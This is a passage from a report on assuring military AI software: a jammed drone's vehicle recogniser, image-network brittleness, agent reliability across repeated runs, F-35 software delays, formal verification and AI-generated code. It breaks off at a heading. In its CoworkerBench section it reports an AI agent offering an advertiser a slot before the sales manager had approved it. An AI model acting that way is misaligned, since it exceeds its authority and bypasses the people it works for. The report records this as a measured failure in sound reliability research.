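Some systems give different answers over time because someone has changed them. The recogniser may label a caged tank as a lorry in May and, after an update, as a tank in June. Each version can still give the same answer every time it receives the same input, so the changed label is evidence of an update rather than randomness. Testers can deal with this by recording which version produced each result, but that is harder with a commercial model running on the supplier's servers, because the supplier may replace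 it.

A few systems keep learning while in use. Their parameters change between inputs, so to repeat a result, a tester has to save and restore the parameters as well as the input.

#### An environment that never repeats

No two flights give the camera the same sequence of images, since the wind moves the aircraft and the light and dust change. Even a deterministic recogniser can therefore label the same tank differently on two flights. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this "practical irreproducibility", because testers may be unable to recreate the exact input that reached the model.

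A changing environment makes any aircraft harder to test, but it usually has little effect on software that follows written rules. The drone's battery rule gives the same result at 61 per cent as at 62. Changes too small for a person to notice matter only if they can alter the software's output, and that sensitivity is separate from non-determinism.

### Opacity, discontinuity and the missing specification

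A system is opaque if nobody can read the reasons for its output. Opacity and non-determinism can occur separately. If one line of code makes a drone turn left or right at random when its link fails, anyone can read the line but still can't predict the turn. The recogniser's output is repeatable, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from its parameters.

Discontinuity means that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Written rules have discontinuities too, such as the battery rule's jump at 20 per cent, but a reviewer can see exactly where they are. An aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and test pilots know from physics where to expect the change. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, no comparable theory predicts where the jumps lie in most learned components.

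To limit the number of tests, testers usually try a system at spaced-out points, such as altitudes of 50, 100 and 150 metres, and assume that it behaves similarly in between. The guidebook warns that this method tends to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, reached the milder conclusion that the performance of image classifiers fell gradually as pictures became less like the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. The two findings are compatible because Lohn was describing averages. As fog thickens, the share of tanks that the recogniser finds might fall steadily from 95 per cent to 70, while its label for one particular tank flips back and forth. A commander sending out 100 drones can plan with the average, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to trust one drone's label for one vehicle.

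The third property is the lack of a specification. Nobody has written an exact statement of what counts as correctly recognising a tank. A program that sorts targets by distance does have an exact specification, which is that the output must contain the same targets as the input, each at least as far away as the one before it. A tester can check any output against that specification without knowing how the program works.

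### An image network that repeats itself exactly

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested image networks with fixed parameters on photographs of everyday objects. They cut each test picture from a slightly larger one, then moved the cut by one pixel, as if someone had turned the camera slightly. The most accurate network they tested, DINOv2, changed its label after 2.4 per cent of random one-pixel shifts. For about 6.5 per cent of pictures, at least one such shift changed the label. With nine-pixel shifts, the figure was about 16 per cent.

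Newer models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In one example in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), moving an image two pixels to the left changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The probabilities the models assigned to their answers changed by large amounts, so the models were not simply hovering around 50 per cent. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tried several harmless changes, including shifts, rotations and added text, and found that at least one flipped the answer for 37.6 per cent of images.

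On a moving drone, such flips can look like randomness. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested software that labels every point in a drone's video. About 26 per cent of the labels changed between one sampled frame and the next, even after the researchers corrected for the camera's movement. Labelling every point is harder than picking out vehicles, so the drone's vehicle recogniser might flip less often.

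Engineers can reduce this kind of discontinuity. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a redesigned image network that gave an image the same label after 99.5 per cent of random whole-pixel shifts, compared with 91.4 per cent for the original network. The redesign did not improve accuracy, which was 81.8 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent for the original.

Making a fixed network more deterministic would achieve nothing, because it already gives the same output for the same input. Discontinuity is the biggest problem for testing. A tiny change to an image can change its label, so a correct label on one image is weak evidence about another that looks the same to a person. Opacity makes this worse because engineers can't find these jumps in advance. Even without the jumps, there would still be no specification to check the network against. Engineers could measure how often it agrees with people's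 labels, but could not prove that it recognises tanks.

### A random search with a known error

Now suppose the drone has lost its link and needs a route home. The route must fit within the remaining battery charge and avoid every air-defence site on the map. A simple program could generate routes at random, check each one against both requirements, and stop at the first that passes. If it finds none after 200 tries, the drone lands.

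This program is non-deterministic because two runs from the same place will usually produce different routes. It fails if none of the routes it draws is acceptable. If at least 5 per cent of the possible routes are acceptable and the draws are independent, the chance of failure after n draws is at most 0.95 to the power n. That is 0.6 per cent for 100 draws and about 1 in 28,500 for 200. The program never returns a route that breaks either of the two requirements, because it checks them exactly.

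Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed and computing environment makes a simulation that uses random numbers fully reproducible. The same applies to the route search. Fixing the seed would help an engineer investigate a crash, but it would not improve the routes, and an opponent who learned the seed might be able to predict them.

The search can still fail badly if its assumptions are wrong. In a narrow valley, perhaps only 0.1 per cent of the possible routes are acceptable, and 200 draws would then miss them all 82 per cent of the time. If the map omits an air-defence site, the program may send the drone over it. Both failures arise almost entirely because the engineers misjudged the operating conditions, not because the search is random. A deterministic search using the same map would also send the drone over the missing site.

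### When repeated runs matter

Non-determinism matters when people rely on a system that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is pⁿ. For example, a system that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row.

The same calculation applies to an AI agent that has to complete a chain of steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). For the chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time. If checks along the way caught and corrected half of the errors, each step would succeed 99.5 per cent of the time and the chain about 90 per cent.

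The 59 per cent figure is relevant when every run has to succeed, as when an agent sends orders that take effect immediately. An officer who asks for five drafts of a report and can tell which are good needs only one success, and the chance of getting at least one is 99.999 per cent.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs by placing AI agents in simulated offices for a working day. In one task, an agent at a television station had to deal with a cancelled local show. It handled the day correctly in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. Across all tasks, the best agent succeeded 68.2 per cent of the time on a single run. It solved 84.0 per cent of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0 per cent in all three.

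If every task had the same 68.2 per cent chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would have solved only 32 per cent of tasks in all three runs. It did better because its failures were concentrated in tasks that were hard for it every time. When tasks differ in difficulty, raising the average success rate to the power n underestimates the share of tasks solved in all n runs.

Successes and failures can cluster heavily by task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31 per cent of single runs and completed an estimated 46.89 per cent of tasks all 20 times, where the simple formula for independent runs would give about 0.002 per cent. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89 per cent of tasks at least once but only an estimated 17.60 per cent all 20 times, so its results must have varied between runs on at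 least three-quarters of the tasks.

A buyer therefore cannot tell from an average success rate whether an agent always fails at certain tasks or fails at random equally often. The difference matters because an agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to manage, since its users can learn to do those tasks themselves. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out this limitation and measures consistency on a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)². An agent scores 0 on a task it completes half the time, 0.64 on one it completes 90 per cent of the time, and 1 on one it always completes or always fails, so consistency is worth having only alongside accuracy.

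Five runs of the drone's recogniser on one stored image will give either five right answers or five wrong ones. In flight, the recogniser receives a stream of slightly different images, and how much a majority vote over five frames reduces errors depends on whether the errors are independent. If each frame were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the vote would be right 99.1 per cent of the time. But all five frames show the same tank under the same net. If the net is what fools the recogniser, most of the five answers will probably be wrong, and voting will help very little.

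### What "correct" would mean for the drone

All of these calculations assume that someone can tell a success from a failure. A requirement that the drone "recognise enemy vehicles" would be too vague for that. Both sides may drive the same model of tank, and a captured tank looks the same as it did before capture. The requirement doesn't specify whether a burnt-out wreck, an inflatable decoy or a civilian lorry carrying shells counts as an enemy vehicle. It also omits how much of the vehicle must be visible, from what height, and how quickly the drone must label it.

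The National Academies committee noted that requirements written in ordinary language are often imprecise, so software can meet them and still not do what people expected. The programmers could settle some of the questions about the drone by listing the vehicle types and excluding wrecks. But they would still have to define "an image that shows a T-90 tank" in terms of the numbers that make up the image. If they could write that definition as an exact rule, the drone could use the rule instead of the learned component. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) found it unclear even how to establish specifications for certifying autonomous systems.

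#### Labelled data and error rates

Developers collect images and have people label them in place of a definition, and the recogniser is correct when it agrees with the labels. This works only where they have images. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a collection covering 15 classes of military vehicle, with 432 ordinary test images. The researchers had camouflaged examples of only seven classes. For camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor, they had 69 images of four classes. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were photographed close up from the ground, so the images would be a poor guide to what a drone sees from above.

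Testers can then count errors. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses two main measures that would also suit vehicles. The miss rate is the share of real targets that the system fails to find. The false discovery rate is the share of its detections that are wrong. If the recogniser finds 90 of 100 enemy vehicles and raises 30 false alarms, the miss rate is 10 per cent and the false discovery rate is 30/120, or 25 per cent.

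The false discovery rate depends on where the drone flies. Over an area of the same size with only ten enemy vehicles, the same recogniser might find nine and again raise 30 false alarms. Its miss rate would still be 10 per cent, but 77 per cent of its detections would be wrong. The two flights would count as equally good under a contract that specified only the miss rate.

Averages can also hide a weakness. Suppose the recogniser finds 95 per cent of 900 vehicles in daylight and 50 per cent of 100 vehicles at dusk. Overall it finds 90.5 per cent, but an enemy who knew about the gap would move at dusk. This is why the thermal-camera researchers reported errors separately by target size, by background and by conditions such as moving clutter. A buyer would also want to separate kinds of mistake, because labelling an ambulance as a tank is much worse than labelling one type of tank as another.

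#### Stated operating conditions

Error rates mean little without a statement of the conditions they apply to. Kapusta and colleagues limit assurance to a system "while operating within its defined scope". For the drone, that scope might be daylight flights over farmland at 50 to 150 metres, against eight listed types of vehicle, with at least half of each vehicle visible.

For a conventional aircraft, such limits define a region where engineers can expect smooth behaviour. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that a learned component's failures may instead be scattered throughout the region. The drone's stated conditions therefore show where the testers gathered their evidence, but do not guarantee that the drone will handle every image within those conditions safely. Some of the conditions are also hard to check in flight. The drone can measure its altitude, but it cannot determine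 whether half of a vehicle is visible if it has not detected the vehicle.

#### Partial properties

Engineers can still write some requirements exactly, even though they cannot define a tank. For the drone, these might include:

- The flight controller blocks any weapon release outside the marked area.
- The recogniser returns its scores within a tenth of a second.
- Moving the image by one pixel does not change the label.
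- If the recogniser loses a confirmed vehicle, the tracker keeps it for at most two more frames and then drops it unless the recogniser finds it again.

The one-pixel requirement follows a definition used by Shifman and Weiss. If f(I) is the label the model gives image I, and T(I, Δ) is the same image moved by Δ, then f(I) should equal f(T(I, Δ)). A program can check this on millions of unlabelled pictures because the check doesn't need the correct label. The two-frame limit comes from *Albireo* (2026), a method for detecting objects in video on small computers. Its designers wanted to bridge "detector flicker", in which the detector briefly misses a visible object, without letting the system track something that has gone.

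For some networks, engineers can prove such properties mathematically, though the National Academies committee noted that the methods have difficulty with large ones. A proof covers only the property in question, so a recogniser that labelled every image "lorry" would still pass the one-pixel test. To guard against this problem, *Same Text, Different Prediction* left 22 of its 180 trained models out of the analysis because they did little better than guessing.

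The buyer therefore needs both exact limits that the drone must never cross and measured error rates for recognition. Neither can replace the other. A drone that stays inside the marked area may still attack the wrong vehicle there.

### Human crews are non-deterministic too

A supporter of the drone could object that this asks more of software than of people. Armed forces certify analysts for such work even though an analyst may give different answers about the same blurred picture on different days. Nobody can read the reasons in the analyst's brain, and nobody has given the analyst an exact definition of a tank.

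The objection is right that unpredictability and opacity do not by themselves rule out certification. According to Lohn, operators such as pilots and nuclear-plant staff earn their licences by passing tests and building up hours of supervised experience, and the authorities keep checking that they are fit for duty. None of this requires them to behave identically every time. It is also fair to compare a machine with real people rather than with perfection. Barres and colleagues put 54 professionals through the same simulated workdays as AI agents, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion.

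But a licensing test covers only part of what a job requires. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that the authorities take many human abilities for granted, such as physical capabilities and a certain maturity. Similarly, an examiner who has seen a trainee recognise a tank in a photograph assumes the trainee would still recognise it if the image shifted by two pixels. Testers of a learned component have to find out which of these assumptions still hold, and they may not think of them all.

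People also differ, while all drones of the same type carry copies of one recogniser. If 200 crews each have an independent 5 per cent chance of falling for a new decoy, about ten will be fooled, and the others may warn them. If the decoy exploits a flaw in the recogniser, most of 200 drones could misidentify it on the same day. Lohn noted that differences among human operators give some protection against fleet-wide failures of this kind. These differences also make people harder to test, because examining every operator in depth is impractical, whereas thorough tests of one recogniser apply to all its copies. He concluded that, for now, software standards were more suitable for AI than operators' licences.

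The best image classifiers of 2020 fell far short of those standards, making more than one mistake per 100 pictures. Lohn calculated that a classifier processing ten pictures a second would need to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet even the least demanding numerical standard used in aviation. People could not meet that standard either, but engineers have spent a century designing aircraft and procedures so that one human mistake rarely causes a disaster. The jammed drone has lost its most important protection of this kind, which is the operator who checks its labels. A crew without a radio can still hold back when something looks odd, whereas the recogniser gives a score to any image it receives.

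A pilot's licence also remains valid through further training, because a pilot who learns to fly at night does not normally forget how to fly by day. Retraining a recogniser, however, can make it worse at tasks it previously did well.

The Department could still borrow the idea of supervised hours. While the link works, an operator could label vehicles before seeing the recogniser's answers, and the unit could record every disagreement. After several hundred flights, the unit would have error rates for its own terrain and weather. Those rates would not cover tricks the enemy had not yet tried, and the unit would have to start a new record after each update to the recogniser.

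## How growing software complexity strains assurance

Even if the jammed drone's recogniser were perfect, the buyer would still have to trust the rest of the drone's software. The flight controller, radio, map and battery monitor follow written rules that an engineer can read, but as the rules multiply, nobody can read them all closely or test every combination that might occur in flight. Large defence programs had this problem long before they used machine learning.

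### How much software there is

Rough estimates that have circulated in defence engineering for some 25 years show how much of a combat aircraft's work has moved into software:

| Aircraft | Year | Share of functions performed by software |
|---|---|---|
| F-4 | 1960 | 8% |
| F-15 | 1975 | 35% |
| F-16 | 1982 | 45% |
| B-2 | 1990 | 65% |
| F-22 | 2000 | 80% |

*Critical Code*, a report by a National Research Council committee for the Department, summarised in 2011, also put the share for military aircraft at more than 80 per cent. The committee found that the Department's code in service was growing more than tenfold every decade, or doubling about every three years. It attributed this growth to the lack of physical limits on software. Programmers can usually add a function to an aircraft without having to find the space and weight that a second gun would need.

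People often measure this growth in lines of code. In 2012, federal auditors put the F-35 fighter's software at about 24 million lines. About 9.5 million of those ran on the aircraft, roughly three times as many as on the F-22. Lockheed Martin, which builds both aircraft, has said the F-35 has more than 8 million lines, more than four times the F-22's total. The first comparison implies about 3 million lines for the F-22 and the second about 2 million, so the two counts probably included different things. Counts can differ depending on whether they include comments, reused code and code generated by a tool.

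A line count roughly measures how much code people have to write, read and maintain. It is a poor guide to how hard the code is to understand or how much damage a mistake would do. One wrong line in the drone's weapon-release check matters more than a thousand wrong lines in its menu screens. Line counts are especially misleading for learned components. A short program can run the drone's recogniser because almost everything that determines its labels is in the parameters rather than the code.

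### Why testers cannot try everything

Suppose the drone's software has 20 settings that can each be on or off, such as night mode, radio silence and automatic return. They allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, configurations. Testing each configuration with its own 20-minute flight would take about 40 years of non-stop flying, and one more setting would double that.

#### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing recovers a good deal of this ground by covering every combination of a few settings at a time. Any two settings can be both off, both on, or on one at a time, which makes four combinations. The 20 settings form 190 pairs, so the testers have 760 combinations to cover. Eight flights are enough:

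1. On the first flight, the testers leave all 20 settings off.
2. For each setting, they pick four of the remaining seven flights and switch it on for those. There are 35 ways to pick four flights out of seven, so every setting can have a different four.

The first flight covers "both off" for every pair of settings. Each setting is on in four of the other seven flights, so any two must be on together at least once. No two settings are on in the same four flights, so each is also on at least once while the other is off. The campaign takes two hours and 40 minutes.

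Eight flights cannot test every combination of every three settings when there are more than four settings. Any three on/off settings have eight combinations, so each flight would have to test a different one for every group of three. A fault that appears only when night mode, radio silence and automatic return are all on could therefore go undetected. Studies of past software failures have found that most involved only one or two settings, so testing pairs is a sensible place to start, but some failures involved as many as six.

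The method also assumes that the tester can list the settings and recognise a wrong result. It works well for switches, but it does not reduce all possible camera images to eight tests.

#### Interactions between parts

Parts of a program can also interfere with one another. For example, a slow map update might delay a drone's steering command. A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 50 parts form 1,225. With five times as many parts, the program has about 27 times as many pairs that could interfere.

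A well-designed system prevents most of these interactions. Suppose the engineers divide the 50 parts into five groups of ten and allow only one defined channel between each pair of groups. Each group has 45 internal pairs, for a total of 225, and there are ten channels between groups, so testers have 235 interactions to consider instead of 1,225. This reduction depends on the barriers between groups holding, so someone needs good evidence that they do.

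#### Updates

Test results describe the version that the testers flew. After an update, engineers use regression testing, repeating old tests to check that functions that used to work still do. If the drone's maker issued an update every month and each needed six weeks of flight tests, a single test team would need 72 weeks to test one year's updates. The team would have to skip some tests, which is safe only if it knows which parts the update could have affected.

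Evidence can also go out of date even when the software has not changed. The National Academies committee gave the example of an encryption program that engineers had proved correct. Researchers later showed how to break it by measuring how long it took to run.

### The F-35's late software

The Department has been upgrading the F-35 with new weapons, sensors and computers. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion part of this work, replaces the aircraft's main processors, memory and cockpit displays. While TR-3 was under development, the program also had to keep improving the software for aircraft with the older TR-2 computers, so the contractor had two lines of software to maintain.

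The best account of what happened comes from DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation that covers the year to September 2025. It compares the last three versions for the older computers:

| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
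| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not set by September 2025 | No |

Version 30R07 was on time only because some planned content was left out. Version 30R08 first flew in December 2021. In February 2024 the operational testers halted their testing of it, citing critical faults and poor stability. They allowed limited testing to resume in October, but mission-level testing did not begin until September 2025, when the squadrons took part in a large exercise.

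During that last year, the testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the new version, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The testers did find the most recent version more stable.

TR-3 was meant to start by reproducing the old computers' functions on new ones. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), test pilots found that its software did not start up reliably, because of software and hardware flaws. The radar and cockpit displays also had problems. The program dealt with the instability by accepting aircraft with a reduced version of the software, which lacked some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 aircraft that could not fight, withholding about $5 million on each. The services used them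 for training.

Lockheed Martin delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Program officials named TR-3 as the main cause, but software was only part of the problem. The new processor's design was immature, a set of sensors was behind schedule, and parts were in short supply across the production line. GAO expected the first combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

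The Aviationist, an aviation news site, reported in March 2026 that no combat-capable aircraft of this kind had reached the US services by the end of September 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues* describes a later audit, in which Air Force officials blamed part of the fiscal 2025 decline on new aircraft whose software prevented them from performing some missions.

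Complexity explains only part of this. Big weapon programs are normally late, and now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The F-35 program also chose to keep building aircraft at a high rate before TR-3 was ready. But faults returned in functions that used to work, as one would expect when a large software program changes faster than its testers can recheck it. The auditors and testers described problems in ordinary software and hardware, so replacing every learned component with written rules would not have prevented them.

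The testers also lacked resources. They needed 12 suitable aircraft to be sure of having eight ready to fly, and funding and contract delays made even eight hard to get. They carried out only three of the year's nine planned cybersecurity tests, mainly because the test team had lost so many staff.

Some software failures on the F-35 go unrecorded. When the aircraft's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them all, so the official reliability figures make the software look more stable than it is. DOT&E recommended that the replacement maintenance system record restarts automatically.

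### Evidence that a computer can check

Automatic records are also central to *Defense Software for a Contested Future*, a report by a National Academies committee. It defines assurance as the consumer's confidence that software "will behave correctly in all circumstances" and will resist malicious attempts to compromise it. Eight flights cannot meet that standard when there are a million possible configurations, however well the testers choose the flights.

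The committee found that defence contracts had emphasised documents and tests instead of requiring the complete secure-development process that good commercial vendors follow. Since 2021, the government has asked commercial suppliers to attest that they follow secure-development practices. It exempted software that agencies develop themselves, and this exemption appears to cover software that contractors write for the Department. Each program the committee heard from seemed to choose its own checking tools and decide which errors it had to fix.

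Defence software also has harder requirements than most commercial software. Lives depend on it, flight controls must respond within fractions of a second, and adversaries, as the National Academies committee put it, "will actively seek to break and disrupt these systems". An error rare enough for a bank to ignore may be very useful to an enemy who can trigger it on purpose.

The committee preferred evidence that one computer produces and another can check. A quality engineer can sign a statement that a red warning light came on and was visible, but someone must repeat the observation after every update. An analysis tool can examine the new code overnight and list what it covered. The committee wanted hand-written arguments mainly for a system's overall design, which should rarely change, and automatic evidence for the components that change often.

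Automated tools do not always produce good evidence. Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can consider every possible behaviour, but they raise false alarms and can miss real faults. Dynamic analysis runs the code, so the failures it finds are real, but each run follows only one path through the program. Studies that the National Academies committee reviewed found that fielded software often has faults in lines that a test had already run, because the test did not run them in the exact way that exposed the fault. Testing 100 per cent of the lines may therefore provide less assurance than it appears to.

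Some programming languages automatically provide a limited guarantee about how a program uses memory. If a program written in C reserves 512 bytes of memory and then writes to the 513th, it may overwrite something else, and an attacker can use that to take control. Languages such as Rust block this kind of access. As the developers of Google's Android system moved to such languages over six years, the share of its security flaws caused by memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent. The committee recommended that the Department strongly encourage the switch. These languages do not check whether a program's decisions are correct, so a drone running software written in Rust could still fly to the wrong destination.

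The National Academies committee made no recommendation on how to use machine learning in building defence software, because it thought the technology was advancing too fast for specific advice to last and expected its general recommendations, such as preferring automatically checked evidence, to hold however the technology changed. It asked the Department to sponsor a separate study of machine learning's risks and benefits. Withholding specific advice was probably wise in 2025, but it left program managers with little help in deciding what would count as good evidence for a vehicle recogniser.

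### Proof instead of samples

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. An engineer writes a specification in exact logical terms, and software checks a proof that the code meets it for every input the specification covers.

Suppose the drone's flight controller counts the seconds since the computer was switched on, using a counter that returns to zero one second after it reaches 65,535. The specification requires that the calculated time since jamming began is never negative. Testers who switch the drone on for an hour at a time would never see a problem. But a unit might leave the computer running in a lorry for 18 hours and 12 minutes, and the counter would then return to zero in the middle of the calculation, making the result negative. An engineer trying to prove that the software meets the requirement would find that the proof fails because of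 this case.

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, provide a good comparison between proof and ordinary engineering. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that its main stages translate programs correctly. In 2011 Yang and colleagues ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and looked for differences in the results. According to the National Academies, Yang's team found hundreds of bugs in mainstream compilers and only a handful in CompCert, all of them in a part that its developers had not verified.

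#### A drone that resisted hackers

DARPA tested this approach on military vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, which began in 2012. One was a small quadcopter that used seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of memory each program can reach. The seL4 developers proved that its security rules hold in an abstract model, that the C code behaves as the model requires, and that the instructions the processor runs match the C code. The quadcopter withstood attacks by a team of professional hackers, according to the National Academies.

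Another vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The hackers had six weeks and started with access to one part of its computer system, which is more than a real attacker could normally expect. They could not get from there into the flight controls. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one team with limited time. The proofs are stronger evidence than the failed attack if their assumptions hold.

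A verified microkernel would let the jammed drone's engineers put the recogniser in a separate compartment, so that a bug in it could not overwrite the flight controller's memory. This is the kind of barrier that reduces 1,225 possible interactions to 235. But the recogniser must still send its labels through the permitted channel, and the microkernel would deliver them even if they were wrong.

Proofs also depend on a model of the world outside the program. If the model omits timing or misdescribes the processor, the drone can fail in ways the proof does not cover. For example, a proof that the software will not release a weapon outside a marked area depends on the navigation system supplying the correct position.

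#### What proof costs

At its release, seL4 had 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or 20 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, most of them written by hand. At the original ratio, 8 million lines of F-35 code would need 160 million lines of proof. The engineers who do this work are also scarce. Most of those behind the committee's examples had a doctorate in a related field or were working on one.

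The ratio can be far better when engineers design the program to be easy to prove. iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft, has 250,000 lines of code and may be the largest system ever formally proved. Its developers used a restricted language and fixed limits in advance, such as the maximum number of aircraft. Their tools could then prove more than 150,000 conditions automatically in about three hours. An old program is a much worse candidate if its developers have forgotten exactly what it should do, because nobody can write its specification.

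Proving that software meets its specification can sometimes be worth the effort. In 2024, Amazon's cloud business replaced the program that decides whether a customer may use a given resource, a decision it makes more than a billion times a second. The engineers proved that the replacement met its specification, and it answered requests three times faster than the old program. When they change the code, they can prove that the new version still meets the specification instead of relying on regression tests to catch any difference. The F-35 program lacked this kind of evidence when old functions stopped working.

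The National Academies committee recommended that DARPA send formal-methods engineers to a few programs to build verified versions of their most critical components. For the drone, those would probably be the weapon-release check, the code that enforces the boundary of the permitted area, and the code that reads incoming radio messages.

### How far proof reaches into neural networks

Engineers can also try to prove properties of a learned component. An early success was Reluplex, a method that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 and applied to an experimental system that advised drones how to avoid other aircraft. The system used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 units that either passed on a signal or output zero. In principle, 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns. Reluplex avoided trying them all by fixing most units as on or off only when the proof required it.

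With this method, the researchers proved that the networks' advice would meet several requirements, and found inputs for which a network violated another requirement. Some of the proofs took hours. Engineers could write down what good advice looked like because the networks' inputs were physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft.

Researchers have compared newer tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2022 tasks included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, far more than Reluplex's networks had. But the number of parameters exaggerates the progress, because the difficulty of a proof also depends on how many inputs it has to cover, and the tasks for that classifier allowed only very small changes to particular pictures.

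For the drone, such a tool might prove that the recogniser would still call one stored photograph a tank after any slight change in the brightness of its pixels. No number of tests could show as much about that photograph. But the proof does not cover the same tank from another angle or with mud on its side, and a thousand such proofs would cover only slight changes in brightness to a thousand photographs. Nobody can prove the more useful claim that the recogniser finds tanks in general, because that task has no exact specification.

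Verification is much more useful for the software around a drone's recogniser than for the recogniser itself. Engineers can prove how the flight controller will respond to any label, including a wrong one.

### When AI writes the code

AI tools now write a great deal of software. This makes assurance harder because there is more code to check, but the tools can also reduce the effort needed for the strongest kind of checking.

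#### More code to check

*Critical Code* put assurance at about half the development cost of a major software project. Suppose a program spends $50 million on writing software and $50 million on checking it. If AI makes writing ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. If the program then writes twice as much code, and checking costs the same per line as before, it spends $10 million on writing and $100 million on checking. The total of $110 million is more than it spent without AI, although it gets twice as much software.

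AI-generated code can contain security weaknesses. Pearce and colleagues found them in about 40 per cent of the code that an early version of GitHub Copilot wrote in their tests, according to the National Academies. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. These studies used models that are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current tools, but they show that code can look right and do its job and still be vulnerable to attack.

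The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires programs to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. The developers remain accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly.

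The instruction also follows the National Academies committee's preference for automatic evidence. It requires all software running on the Department's networks to come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how its developers built it and how secure it is. Programs must also record the AI models and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. These records may be hard to keep accurate. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for the Department's software teams, warns that code written by AI agents complicates records of where software came from.

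For the drone, a person would have to approve an AI-generated change to the weapon-release check, but perhaps not a change to the colours on the operator's map. This rule is safe only if the map display cannot affect the weapon. If all parts of the program share the same memory, a fault in the display might corrupt the release check, even though reviewers had approved no change that looked dangerous. A verified barrier between the display and the release check would make the rule much more reliable.

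Human approval is also limited by how fast reviewers can read. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 50 hours for 10,000 lines, which an AI tool can produce in far less time. If reviewers hurry to keep up, they will still sign every change, but their signatures will be weaker evidence that the code was checked carefully.

#### Cheaper proofs

Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this problem. Finding a proof can take months of skilled work, but a small, well-tested program can check each step. The checker rejects any step that does not follow, so the Department can accept a proof without trusting its source, even if that source is an AI model that makes frequent mistakes.

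The National Academies committee expected AI to help people write proofs and translate requirements into formal specifications. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This weakens the old objection that verification takes too many rare experts. If an AI tool can repair 200,000 lines of proof after every change to the code, keeping a verified component up to date also takes much less work.

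Mistakes are then most likely to survive in the specification. Suppose engineers ask an AI tool for a flight controller that provably never releases a weapon outside the marked area. A controller that never releases a weapon at all would meet that specification. The engineers would notice this on the first test flight, but they might not notice that the specification omits what should happen if the marked area changes during a flight. A person who understands the mission still has to read the specification, which should be much shorter than the code, and look for what is missing.

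For now, making proofs easier to produce helps mainly with components that have an exact specification, while AI tools can generate code for almost anything. The amount of unproved software may therefore keep growing even as the most critical parts become safer. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes a widening gap between the speed at which the Department fields software and the speed at which it can test it. One of its proposals is to count validated developmental test results towards operational test findings earlier, which would avoid repeated work but would not replace trials with ordinary users.

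This pressure may affect small drones first. An article in War on the Rocks argues that crewed aircraft and ships risk missing the benefits of AI-written software while small uncrewed systems, which have lighter assurance processes, improve faster. It recommends giving engineers on crewed platforms isolated compartments where they can try new programs on live data without endangering the vehicle. A lighter process makes sense for a camera drone because a crash costs little and nobody is on board. It is harder to justify once the drone carries a weapon and can lose its link to the operator, because people on the ground are then at risk.

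## How test results and other evidence support confidence

Nobody can prove that a jammed drone's recognition software will find tanks in all conditions, so the buyer relies mostly on trials. A standard formula gives the number of successful flights needed to support a given level of confidence.

### How many flights without a failure

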